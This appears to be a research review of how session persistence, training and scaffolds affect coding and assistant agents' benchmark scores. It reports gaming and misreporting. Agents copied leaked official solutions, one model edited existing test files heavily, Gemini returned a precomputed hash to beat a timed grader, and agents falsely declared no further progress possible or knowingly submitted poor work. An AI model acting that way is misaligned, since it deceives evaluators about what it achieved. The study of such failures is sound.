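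ProgramBench is a relatively easy case for fresh starts because a new session can recover a lost fact by running the original program. Most engineering projects have no such program, so clearing the conversation can permanently lose a requirement that was not recorded elsewhere.

Every new session on a large program also inherits the program's design. On delta, the continued GPT-5.6 Sol session had written nearly all its code in one file of more than 7,000 lines. At equal cost, later sessions stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points behind a team of agents that had split its code into modules, whether those sessions resumed the conversation or started fresh. The single file may not be the reason, since GPT-6.1 Sol also kept nearly all its code for delta in one file and its fresh sessions roughly caught up with the team. But a fresh session on a large program usually repairs the design it inherits, whereas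 on a short contest program it can start over with a new one.

The two kinds of experiment may also disagree less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues compared the arms over 30 proposals, soon after the reset. Lyu and colleagues followed theirs for up to 12 hours, and in most cases the early lead had largely disappeared by the end. If they had stopped after one hour, they would have reported six wins out of six. Nobody has yet followed a single forgetting agent on a scored problem long enough to see whether the continued session catches up.

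Without a score, it is harder for a developer to decide when to clear the conversation. Lyu and colleagues suggest clearing it when the score stops rising, but an agent on a real project can't observe that. Cai and colleagues used a fixed schedule so they didn't have to detect plateaus. The agent's own statements may provide another signal. The agents on the clock-cycle problem wrongly said that no further improvement was possible, but they were right that they had stopped making progress. A scaffold could respond to such a statement by starting a fresh session on the same files instead of ending the run.

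## Does experience from earlier tasks help an agent with later ones?

An agent that has finished rebuilding delta might next be given a different program to rebuild. Its scaffold could start a new session or continue the old one, which contains everything the agent has read, written and concluded. The second job needs nothing from the first, unlike a new session partway through one job, which still needs the earlier code. Any help or harm from continuing the old session therefore comes from the knowledge, habits and leftover files it carries over.

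### The same tasks in fresh and lasting sessions

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, ran each of a set of tasks from two existing benchmarks under two conditions. The agent either started a fresh session for each task or worked through a series of up to 40 tasks in one persistent session. The tasks, graders and scaffold were the same in both conditions, so each task's two results can be compared directly.

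GAIA2 tests a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone. The agent looks up information in Search tasks and changes something, such as a calendar entry, in Execution tasks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of issues from real software repositories.

| | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 20 series of 4 to 20 tasks | 11 series of 20 to 40 tasks |
| Conversation | Continues, with compaction | Continues, with compaction |
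| Agent's own scripts and notes | Stay in its home directory | Stay in its home directory |
| What the agent works on | The phone's data, including all earlier changes | The repository as it stood when the next issue began |

Reloading the repository makes the comparison clean on SWE-Bench Pro. In benchmarks built on an evolving codebase, such as the chains of 20 requests that Cuadron and Gupta used, the agent starts the tenth request from the code left by its work on the first nine. No standard fresh-session run starts from that code. If the agent fails, the score doesn't show whether the earlier code or the long session was the cause.

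GAIA2 has a milder version of this problem, because if an agent deletes the wrong contact, that contact is still missing in later tasks. Froger and colleagues ordered the tasks so that a correct solution never makes a later task impossible, and dropped the 65 of 160 Execution tasks that didn't fit such an order. Errors still carry over, so a lower score on GAIA2 may come from damaged data as well as from the conversation.

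They tested three models, with five runs per task on GAIA2 and three on SWE-Bench Pro. The table lists the average success rate in fresh sessions first, then in persistent ones.

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% |

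On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, which could easily be noise. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points, with similar losses in all three columns, though only its Execution loss is smaller than the margin of error. In fresh sessions, the three models scored within 3.4 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro, so their ordinary benchmark scores did not predict that one of them would do worse in a persistent session.

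Results can become less consistent in lasting sessions even when the average holds steady. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 solved 57.4% of tasks at least once in lasting sessions, compared with 56.2% in fresh ones, but the share it solved in all three runs fell from 44% to 40%. This share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. A likely reason is that fresh runs of a task all begin from the same state, whereas lasting sessions reach the same task with different histories.

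The paper's example of this effect is GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of tasks solved every time reportedly fell from 44.5% to 36.9% while the average hardly changed. The paper's figures can't all be right. If GPT-5.4 solved 60.2% of tasks at least once and 36.9% every time, its average could be at most 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. If the 60.2% and 53.6% figures are correct, the share solved every time fell by about 4 points or less.

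### Less work, and a script that stops at 130 contacts

Lasting sessions did reduce the agents' output tokens, by 20–60% across the models and benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek v4 Pro went from 31,100 output tokens per task to 12,600, and Opus 4.6 from 14,600 to 7,900. The drop on GAIA2 began with the second task, long before the context window was full, so a shortage of space can't explain it. Total cost may have fallen less, since the histories were longer.

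Some of this saving was probably real learning. On SWE-Bench Pro, all three models opened 24–32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so without losing accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort the most, but it often committed early to broad, poorly targeted changes. It also edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

On GAIA2, the agents increasingly wrote small Python scripts to process data, and these stayed in the home directory for later tasks. One script fetched the phone's contacts ten at a time and stopped at a hard-coded limit of 130. Suppose the address book has 150 entries and a later task asks for all Swedish contacts under 40. The agent reuses the script, filters the 130 records correctly and misses any matches among the last 20. The script has worked before and gives no error message. Another agent's script avoided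 the problem by reading the total number of contacts from the phone and continuing until it had them all.

Across 1,574 runs in persistent sessions, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when their script assumed a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked that it had every record. The check may explain the gap, but the comparison combines different models and tasks, and a model that writes careless scripts may make other mistakes too. In their survey of persistent agents, Ding and colleagues describe the general risk that an agent will extract a skill from one success and reuse it in a situation it doesn't fit.

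Information an agent carries forward can also inflate its score. Froger and colleagues excluded a pilot in which a faulty setup left the repository's hidden history readable. Persistent agents found the official solutions there during the first tasks and were solving everything by the third. This improvement never occurred in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. A leak can therefore make persistence look extremely effective while hardly affecting the fresh-session results.

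### A larger context window lowers the score

If persistent sessions hurt performance because compaction discards information, a larger window should help. Froger and colleagues repeated the SWE-Bench Pro series with a one-million-token window, so the conversation could grow to about 900,000 tokens with almost no summarizing. Fresh sessions never came near 200,000 tokens, so the same baseline works for both window sizes.

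| Model | Change from fresh sessions, 200,000-token window | Change from fresh sessions, 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -0.2 points | -4.3 points |
| Opus 4.6 | -0.8 points | -7.1 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | -6.1 points | -15.1 points |

Every model did worse when its context held more of its history. But limiting the context window to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2 forced frequent summaries, and success in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points. With this window, two of the three models wrote more in lasting sessions than in fresh ones, apparently to regenerate what the summaries had left out. The small window also produced the study's clearest benefit of persistence, with Opus 4.6 solving 88.4% of Search tasks in a lasting session and 82.8% in fresh ones, perhaps because its saved scripts kept raw data out of a crowded context.

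Froger and colleagues infer three competing effects. A long history makes the model reason worse, compacting it into a summary loses information, and the agent adapts to what it has already seen, for better or worse. The third effect appears on SWE-Bench Pro in token use before and after each summary. Just before a summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro used 29% as many output tokens as it did in fresh sessions, and just after a summary it used 46% as many. Its success rate didn't change measurably, so the extra work after a summary may have been mostly relearning.

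The experiment doesn't measure the three effects separately. It also has no arm that clears the conversation between tasks but keeps the home directory, so it can't show whether the saved scripts would help without the long history. The paper concludes that agents need training inside lasting sessions, but for unrelated tasks, resetting after every task is simpler. It gave about the same average accuracy as a lasting session for two models and better accuracy for the third.

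### Training inside lasting sessions

Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning on separate tasks. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. Every attempt starts without any history from earlier tasks, so the model never practices using it. Seq-RL, an alternative from Froger and colleagues, starts each attempt partway through a long session.

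They first let an untrained copy of the model, Muse Glimmer-30B, work through a series of assistant tasks until its history exceeded about 100,000 tokens. Only about a quarter of those early tasks succeeded, so the history contained plenty of mistakes. They saved that state and had the model continue from it eight times, through the next six tasks. For every task except the last, the reward was

R = 0.85 × (score on this task) + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks in the same continuation).

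The second term rewards the agent for leaving behind something useful. To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained other versions on the same 9,600 tasks, none of which involved software engineering, and tested them all on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Lasting sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | -20.2 |
| Separate tasks, empty history | 46.3% | 24.4% | -21.9 |
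| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | -6.3 |
| Series of six tasks, empty history at the start | 47.6% | 36.9% | -10.7 |
| Seq-RL: series of six after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | -6.0 |

Ordinary training did not help in persistent sessions, while Seq-RL removed more than two-thirds of the gap. Most of that improvement came from training with a long history, since adding the series of six tasks raised accuracy by less than a point. The series did reduce output tokens by 21–41% compared with training on separate tasks after a long history. The reward for later tasks may also have helped, but the margins of error with and without it overlap.

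After Seq-RL, the model also tested its work more in persistent sessions. Before training, it spent 1.1 turns per task running tests in these sessions, compared with 3.8 in fresh ones. After training, it spent 2.7, while still using less than half the output tokens it used in fresh sessions.

These results complicate comparisons between persistent and fresh scaffolds. The five versions of the model differ by at most 2.2 points in fresh sessions but by up to 17.6 points in persistent ones. An experimenter who tested only the original model would conclude that persistent sessions do severe harm, when much of that harm comes from how the model was trained. Seq-RL's evidence comes from a single 30-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

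### Passing on lessons without the session

A scaffold can also discard the old session and carry over only a short account of what the agent learned. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested this with seven models on tasks in which an agent tries to improve a piece of code or a machine-learning model and is scored from 0 to 1. Each model wrote a file of lessons from its best run on each of four source tasks, covering what had worked, what had failed and what might apply elsewhere. It then attempted each of 19 other tasks three times with the lessons from a related source task, and these runs were compared with runs without lessons.

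DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score rose by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and GLM-5.2's by 0.040. Opus 4.7 was virtually unchanged (+0.001), and Gemini 3.1 Pro and LongCat-2.0 did slightly worse. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. That is a substantial benefit, but a general checklist written by a developer might have had the same effect.

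More specific lessons sometimes misled the agents. Opus 4.7 had learned to speed up programs by storing earlier results for reuse, and it spent six rounds trying this on a task where nearly every input was new. Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned a trick for satisfying graders. On a task about computing a cryptographic hash quickly, it calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although its hashing was no faster. Gemini's best scores rose by only 0.003 on average over the 19 tasks, and without this false gain they would have fallen by about 0.03.

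The form of the experience also affected scores. For the three models tested with both, written lessons raised the average score by 0.035, while access to the complete files of the old task lowered it by 0.007. Models did better with their own lessons than with another model's. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 from its own lessons and lost 0.012 with LongCat's. LongCat also did worse with GLM's lessons than with its own, although GLM is the stronger model.

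Li and colleagues also measured the value of experience within a task, by copying each run near its midpoint and erasing the conversation, notes and code comments from one copy. For six of the seven models, the next version of the program was better on average when the experience was kept. The gain was 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and largest for LongCat, at 0.145. This is compatible with the successful fresh starts on long jobs, because most of those kept notes or records and they usually came after progress had slowed. This test erased the notes too and measured only the next version.

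Even here, remembering an earlier conclusion could do harm. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and abandoned it. The copy of DeepSeek that remembered this kept using the weaker algorithm and was overtaken by the copy without the memory, which implemented the stronger one correctly.

### When later tasks can break earlier ones

In the SWE-Bench Pro series, the scaffold reloads the repository, so an agent can't break its own earlier solutions as it could in ordinary development. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides 112 large programming projects into more than 5,300 units, some of which depend on others. Once the agent finishes a unit, the benchmark keeps running that unit's tests while the agent works on the rest.

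When an agent stopped, the scaffold could start a fresh session in the same workspace to continue the remaining work. For the best combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, this raised the share of fully solved projects from 17% to 25%. As on ProgramBench, agents had stopped when they could still have made progress. The comparison doesn't establish that a fresh session is better than continuing the old one, because the runs without a restart did less work and no run resumed the old conversation.

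The researchers also examined four ways of keeping an agent at work, and in all of them the agents broke finished units.

| Method | Projects solved | Checks per run that found newly broken work |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with a standing goal | 20.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code with a standing goal | 17.6% | 0.13 |
| Claude Code dividing work among several agents | 24.1% | 0.36 |
| Ralph loop of fresh sessions | 7.8% | 0.17 |

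The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods, because they ran with different models and one was tested on ten more projects than the others. A low number in the last column isn't necessarily good, since an agent can only break what it has already finished, and some agents may have finished little. The Ralph loop appears to have used Opus 4.7, the same model that solved 25% of projects with ordinary restarts, and both methods start fresh sessions on the same files. The large difference between them must come from other details of the scaffold or the runs.

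The agents could run the units' tests, but they never saw the results of the benchmark's checks. Some of the broken work may therefore be due to this missing feedback. The agents also wrote few tests to protect their finished work, at most 28 per project on average, compared with 44 in the projects' own test suites.

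## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

Several groups have kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold to study gaps like the one between the Ralph loop and ordinary restarts on LoopsBench. The differences they found range from undetectable to almost 48 percentage points. The largest mostly come from scaffolds poorly suited to the task or the model. Well-built coding scaffolds usually differ by a few points, though some models do much better in one than in another.

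### Large gaps

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases in which the scaffold changed a model's score. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first- and sixth-ranked models in SEAL.

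The widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in more than one scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

SWE-agent's designers built it to repair code, whereas the generalist scaffold must handle many kinds of task and makes the model take every action by writing Python. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed HAL's data and found that, after allowing for cost and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They warn that their results depend heavily on using this generalist scaffold as the baseline. Most other scaffolds would look very good against a baseline that had no tools.

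Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per combination and at most 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold had no compaction, retries or checks. The improved one compacted the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to a saved state.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
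|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

All three models gained 8.5 to 13 points from the full scaffold, which is good evidence that its additions helped. The researchers calculate that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than which leading model is used.

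The 7.8 is high largely because they picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard but designed the three scaffolds to differ. The variance between the models may be mostly noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that two runs of one unchanged setup typically disagree on 13% of the hardest tasks in this benchmark. At that rate, three equally good models would show a variance of about 2.2 squared points by chance, and the observed variance averaged 2.4. Almost any real scaffold effect would look large compared with such a small variance.

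The models' ranking also changed from one scaffold to another, but some of the changes came from very small differences in score. In the improved scaffold, for example, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by one attempt in 200.

### A pre-registered test

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, recorded four predictions before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require web research, calculation or reading an attached file. Starace gave 53 easier and 86 harder questions to five models in three scaffolds, and planned three attempts at each. About 94% of the planned runs finished.

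The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop of tool calls and results. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third made the model write a complete plan before it received any tools.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds. On the harder questions, it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts that hit a software error in Anthropic's web-fetching tool. Counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds to 14 points. Excluding them may remove unusually hard or easy questions, so the true effect is uncertain. The error did not occur with GPT-5.5, whose scores differed across scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

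Starace correctly predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model. Two other predictions failed:

- More capable models were supposed to depend less on their scaffold. On the harder questions, without the faulty attempts, the gap was 28 points for Opus, 22 for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Planning first was supposed to help most on questions with attached documents. It did so in one of ten combinations of model and difficulty, and that result disappeared without the faulty attempts. Only 16 questions had such documents, so this was a weak test.

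The remaining prediction was that the planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones. This was broadly right for the Claude models, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not clearly benefit at either difficulty level.

The 28-point gap may come entirely from differences in tools rather than the structure of the scaffold. ReAct agents had a web browser, while agents in the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about the same amount over ReAct in both of those scaffolds, so its large gain coincides with the change in tools. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, and a separate planning step might help less with it on.

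Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan first, clearly fewer than with the planner, actor and rater. Both setups had the same tools, so the tools can't explain this large difference.

### Small gaps

METR normally tests agents in two of its own scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions and rates them before one is carried out. Some readers suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given the engineering behind them. In a February 2026 note, METR compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

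METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not significantly. These percentages measure the consistency of a difference, not its size, so a moderate gap in either direction remains possible. It had also paired each model with whichever of METR's own scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe, seemed to suit the model better.

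Raising Opus's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. METR tried the larger budget because the results had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may use Codex better. It also thought that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could moderately improve both Claude Code and Codex.

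Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with one run per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 million and 1.5 million |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 840,000 with both models |

The largest gap in success between scaffolds is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. The gap in token use is about 40-fold, but it is probably exaggerated because Goose's recorded total may cover only part of its use. That total averages under 800 tokens per turn, while mini-SWE-agent, a much leaner scaffold, uses about 800 tokens per call on instructions and tool descriptions alone. OpenCode and OpenHands, which reported tokens in the same format, solved the same number of tasks, but OpenCode used 1.4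 to 1.8 times as many tokens.

The three scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar with both models. Goose often stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Some of this difference reflects the limits, since OpenCode was the only scaffold without a 40-turn cap.

In *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent must find and fix an unreported bug in each of 200 web applications. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 42.5% of the tasks in Codex, 40.0% in Cursor, 37.5% in Kimi Code and 35.0% in both Claude Code and Meta's Muse Code. The researchers give no confidence intervals. With 200 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst of the five scaffolds could be due to chance.

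A few lines of instructions had a larger effect on another model. When Yao and colleagues removed the request to test the application in a browser, GLM 5.3 used a browser on only 6 of the 200 tasks, and its score fell from 43.5% to 31.5%. Scaffolds include standing instructions like this one, so a 12-point gap between two scaffolds can come from an instruction that a developer could add in a minute.

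### Changing the scaffold and changing nothing

Liu and Han add the control that most of these comparisons lack, which is to run the same setup again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then counted the tasks whose outcome differed between two runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median results were:

| What differed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
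|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to 1.2. The scores were this close even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, about twenty times as many as mini-SWE-agent.

Liu and Han also show that a single run can mislead researchers into reporting a scaffold effect. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

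The scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why the results disagree

The simplest explanation is that the large gaps often involve a scaffold that barely works for the job. Liu and Han cite an extreme example in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That gap reflects how well the experimenters connected the software, so it isn't an effect of the scaffold's design.

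A simple scaffold can score well once the model and its tools work together correctly. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), researchers removed mismatches between what models tried to do and what their tools did. A plain single-agent loop then matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the tasks. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each model maker's own scaffold with deepagents, a scaffold that works with many models, on 80 private tasks with two runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents (95% interval -10.0 to 7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (interval -4.4 to 6.9).

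The small average difference for Opus combines two opposite results. In Anthropic's scaffold, Opus scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on programming contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and treats it as a pattern to test again. If it holds up, which scaffold appears better could depend on a benchmark's mix of tasks.

Claude Code and Codex also serve people who check in on the work, which puts them at a disadvantage in an unattended test. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end many runs with a short report and an offer to do more, which nobody was there to accept. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 realized at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model was reluctant to reopen items it had already checked off its to-do list.

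An agent that stops to report may therefore score lower in one unattended session than it would in a continued one.

### A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another

Averages over several models can hide large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks. The likely cause is how OpenCode handled responses that reached the maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the run, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

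*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaffold can change which of two leading models appears stronger. The study tested six scaffolds on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and scored one run per task.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5: tasks solved | GPT-6 Astra: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
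| Pi | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Code | 31 | not tested |
| Codex | not tested | 35 |

Gaps of a few tasks mean little here, but Claude's fall from 36 to 19 is too large to be luck. The run records show several ways a scaffold can lower a model's score. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra avoided much of this risk by setting its own time limits on most commands.

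OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit command that lacked a required part. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks in the study. For the other four models, the best scaffold changed with the benchmark.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) also found that scaffold rankings change with the model and the benchmark. It separately counted how often an agent finished normally and submitted something the grader could score. For some models, the scaffold with the best score was not the one whose runs most often ended this way.

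Training may create some of these pairings, because developers can train a model inside their own scaffold, where it learns habits that fit the scaffold's tools. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives small-scale evidence from web tasks, where further training made a model's preferences among actions specific to the scaffold it trained in.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a model developed together with its scaffold. After training on example solutions, the model solved 35.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks in its own scaffold and 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent, which was unfamiliar to it. It ended 155 tasks without changing the code when run in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 64 in its own scaffold.

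A scaffold can also become too specialized for one model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds scaffolds for security tasks. A scaffold it built for Muse Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, by 24.5 points, but a scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

Commercial models do not reliably score higher in their maker's own scaffold. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks that Li, Zhou and colleagues used, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond Final Scores* compared Claude Code, each maker's own scaffold and OpenCode on long AI research tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a model's average best-of-three score by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models ranked in the same order in every scaffold.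 Training a model in one scaffold may bring only a small gain there, or makers may train their models in many scaffolds.

### When the scaffold does the hard step

Two models can get the same score because the scaffold handles the steps on which they would have differed. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to download trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest.

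In the original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed requests, went through the pages, cleaned the records and submitted them. The model had little to do beyond filling in the query. On the public leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The scoring program was also flawed. It checked only the format of a submission, so invented records in the correct format scored as high as real ones. The researchers therefore changed both the scaffold and the scoring. In one test, they ran seven models five times each on a task with duplicate records and scored each submission from 0 to 1 against the true records.

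| Model | Scaffold does the steps | Model does the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so they could not have been distinguished by better scoring alone. The models differed only when they had to do the steps themselves. On a wider set of tasks, the stronger models also differed. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 but scored zero in its worst run, while Haiku averaged 0.92 and never scored below 0.79.

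When the model has to do every step itself, a score of zero may reflect trouble copying out a long list rather than poor decisions about retries or duplicates. Llama could fetch most of the records but failed to write them out in a valid submission, and GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything in the test above. However the steps are divided between model and scaffold, the score doesn't measure the model alone, so a fair report has to state which steps the scaffold performed.

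A scaffold for rebuilding delta could hide differences between models in the same way. If it ran the original and the new program on thousands of generated inputs and gave the agent a list of every mismatch, a model bad at thinking of tests would look nearly as good as one excellent at it. Persistent scaffolds often take over such steps, which can give them an advantage unrelated to the state they keep.

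### Persistence is only one part of a scaffold

Most of these studies replace the whole scaffold, including its instructions, tools, time limits, stopping rules and handling of history. Claude Code compacts a long conversation and mini-SWE-agent doesn't, yet their scores were almost equal on the 445 tasks. Compaction may have made no difference there, or it may have helped while something else in Claude Code did equal harm. We can't tell which from this comparison. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the full scaffold could return to saved states, but it also gained several kinds of checking.

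The coding studies also give persistent scaffolds little opportunity to help. Liu and Han used a new container for each attempt, and Arjmandi used a new virtual machine, so no later session could use the agent's saved notes. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, and Arjmandi after 20. Some other studies allowed up to eight hours, but the agent still started each task without any earlier work of its own.

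*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) comes closer to testing the handling of history alone. Both arms used the same scaffold and kept the same record of the conversation. In one arm, the scaffold also shortened older tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. This arm did better on all three coding benchmarks when the context window was small, but the two arms were close on two of the three when it was large. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' findings, though the interventions may explain part of the difference between the arms.

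Liu and Han's runs rarely overflowed the context window. The main exception was Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, where 11 of 45 runs on the hard tasks overflowed. Even those overflows had little effect on its score, because the other two scaffolds failed most of the same tasks. On a ten-hour attempt at delta, an unmodified mini-SWE-agent would probably overflow and stop with hours left, so its tie with Claude Code on shorter tasks is weak evidence of how the two would compare on delta.

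## What must be equal before two scaffolds are compared?

One scaffold can outscore another because its agent does more checking before it stops. Lyu and colleagues found a clear example on atlas, a ProgramBench task in which the agent rebuilds a tool for managing database schemas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests by the time it declared the task finished. When it could delegate to subagents, extra agents with their own conversations and a shared workspace, it passed 77%. If the researchers had compared only these two setups, they might have attributed the 30-point difference to the multi-agent structure.

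They also ran a single agent with one added instruction, which was to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code, record the exact outputs, and check every recorded behavior before finishing. This agent passed 75%, at about an eighth of the cost of the run with subagents.

| Setup on atlas | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 47%, $2.20 | 88%, $4.70 |
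| Single agent told to probe the original | 75%, $3.80 | 88%, $5.00 |
| Main agent with subagents | 77%, $31.00 | 90%, $11.70 |

One instruction could replace the subagents because they did work that a single agent can also do. On atlas and three similar tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents wrote none of the final code. They mostly ran the original program and reported what it did. Without the instruction, the single agent stopped after narrow checks. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, it captured normal output and error messages together when it compared its program with the original, so it never noticed that its own error messages went to the wrong output stream. Between 56 and 75 hidden tests per run failed for that reason alone, and the runs with subagents passed all of those tests.

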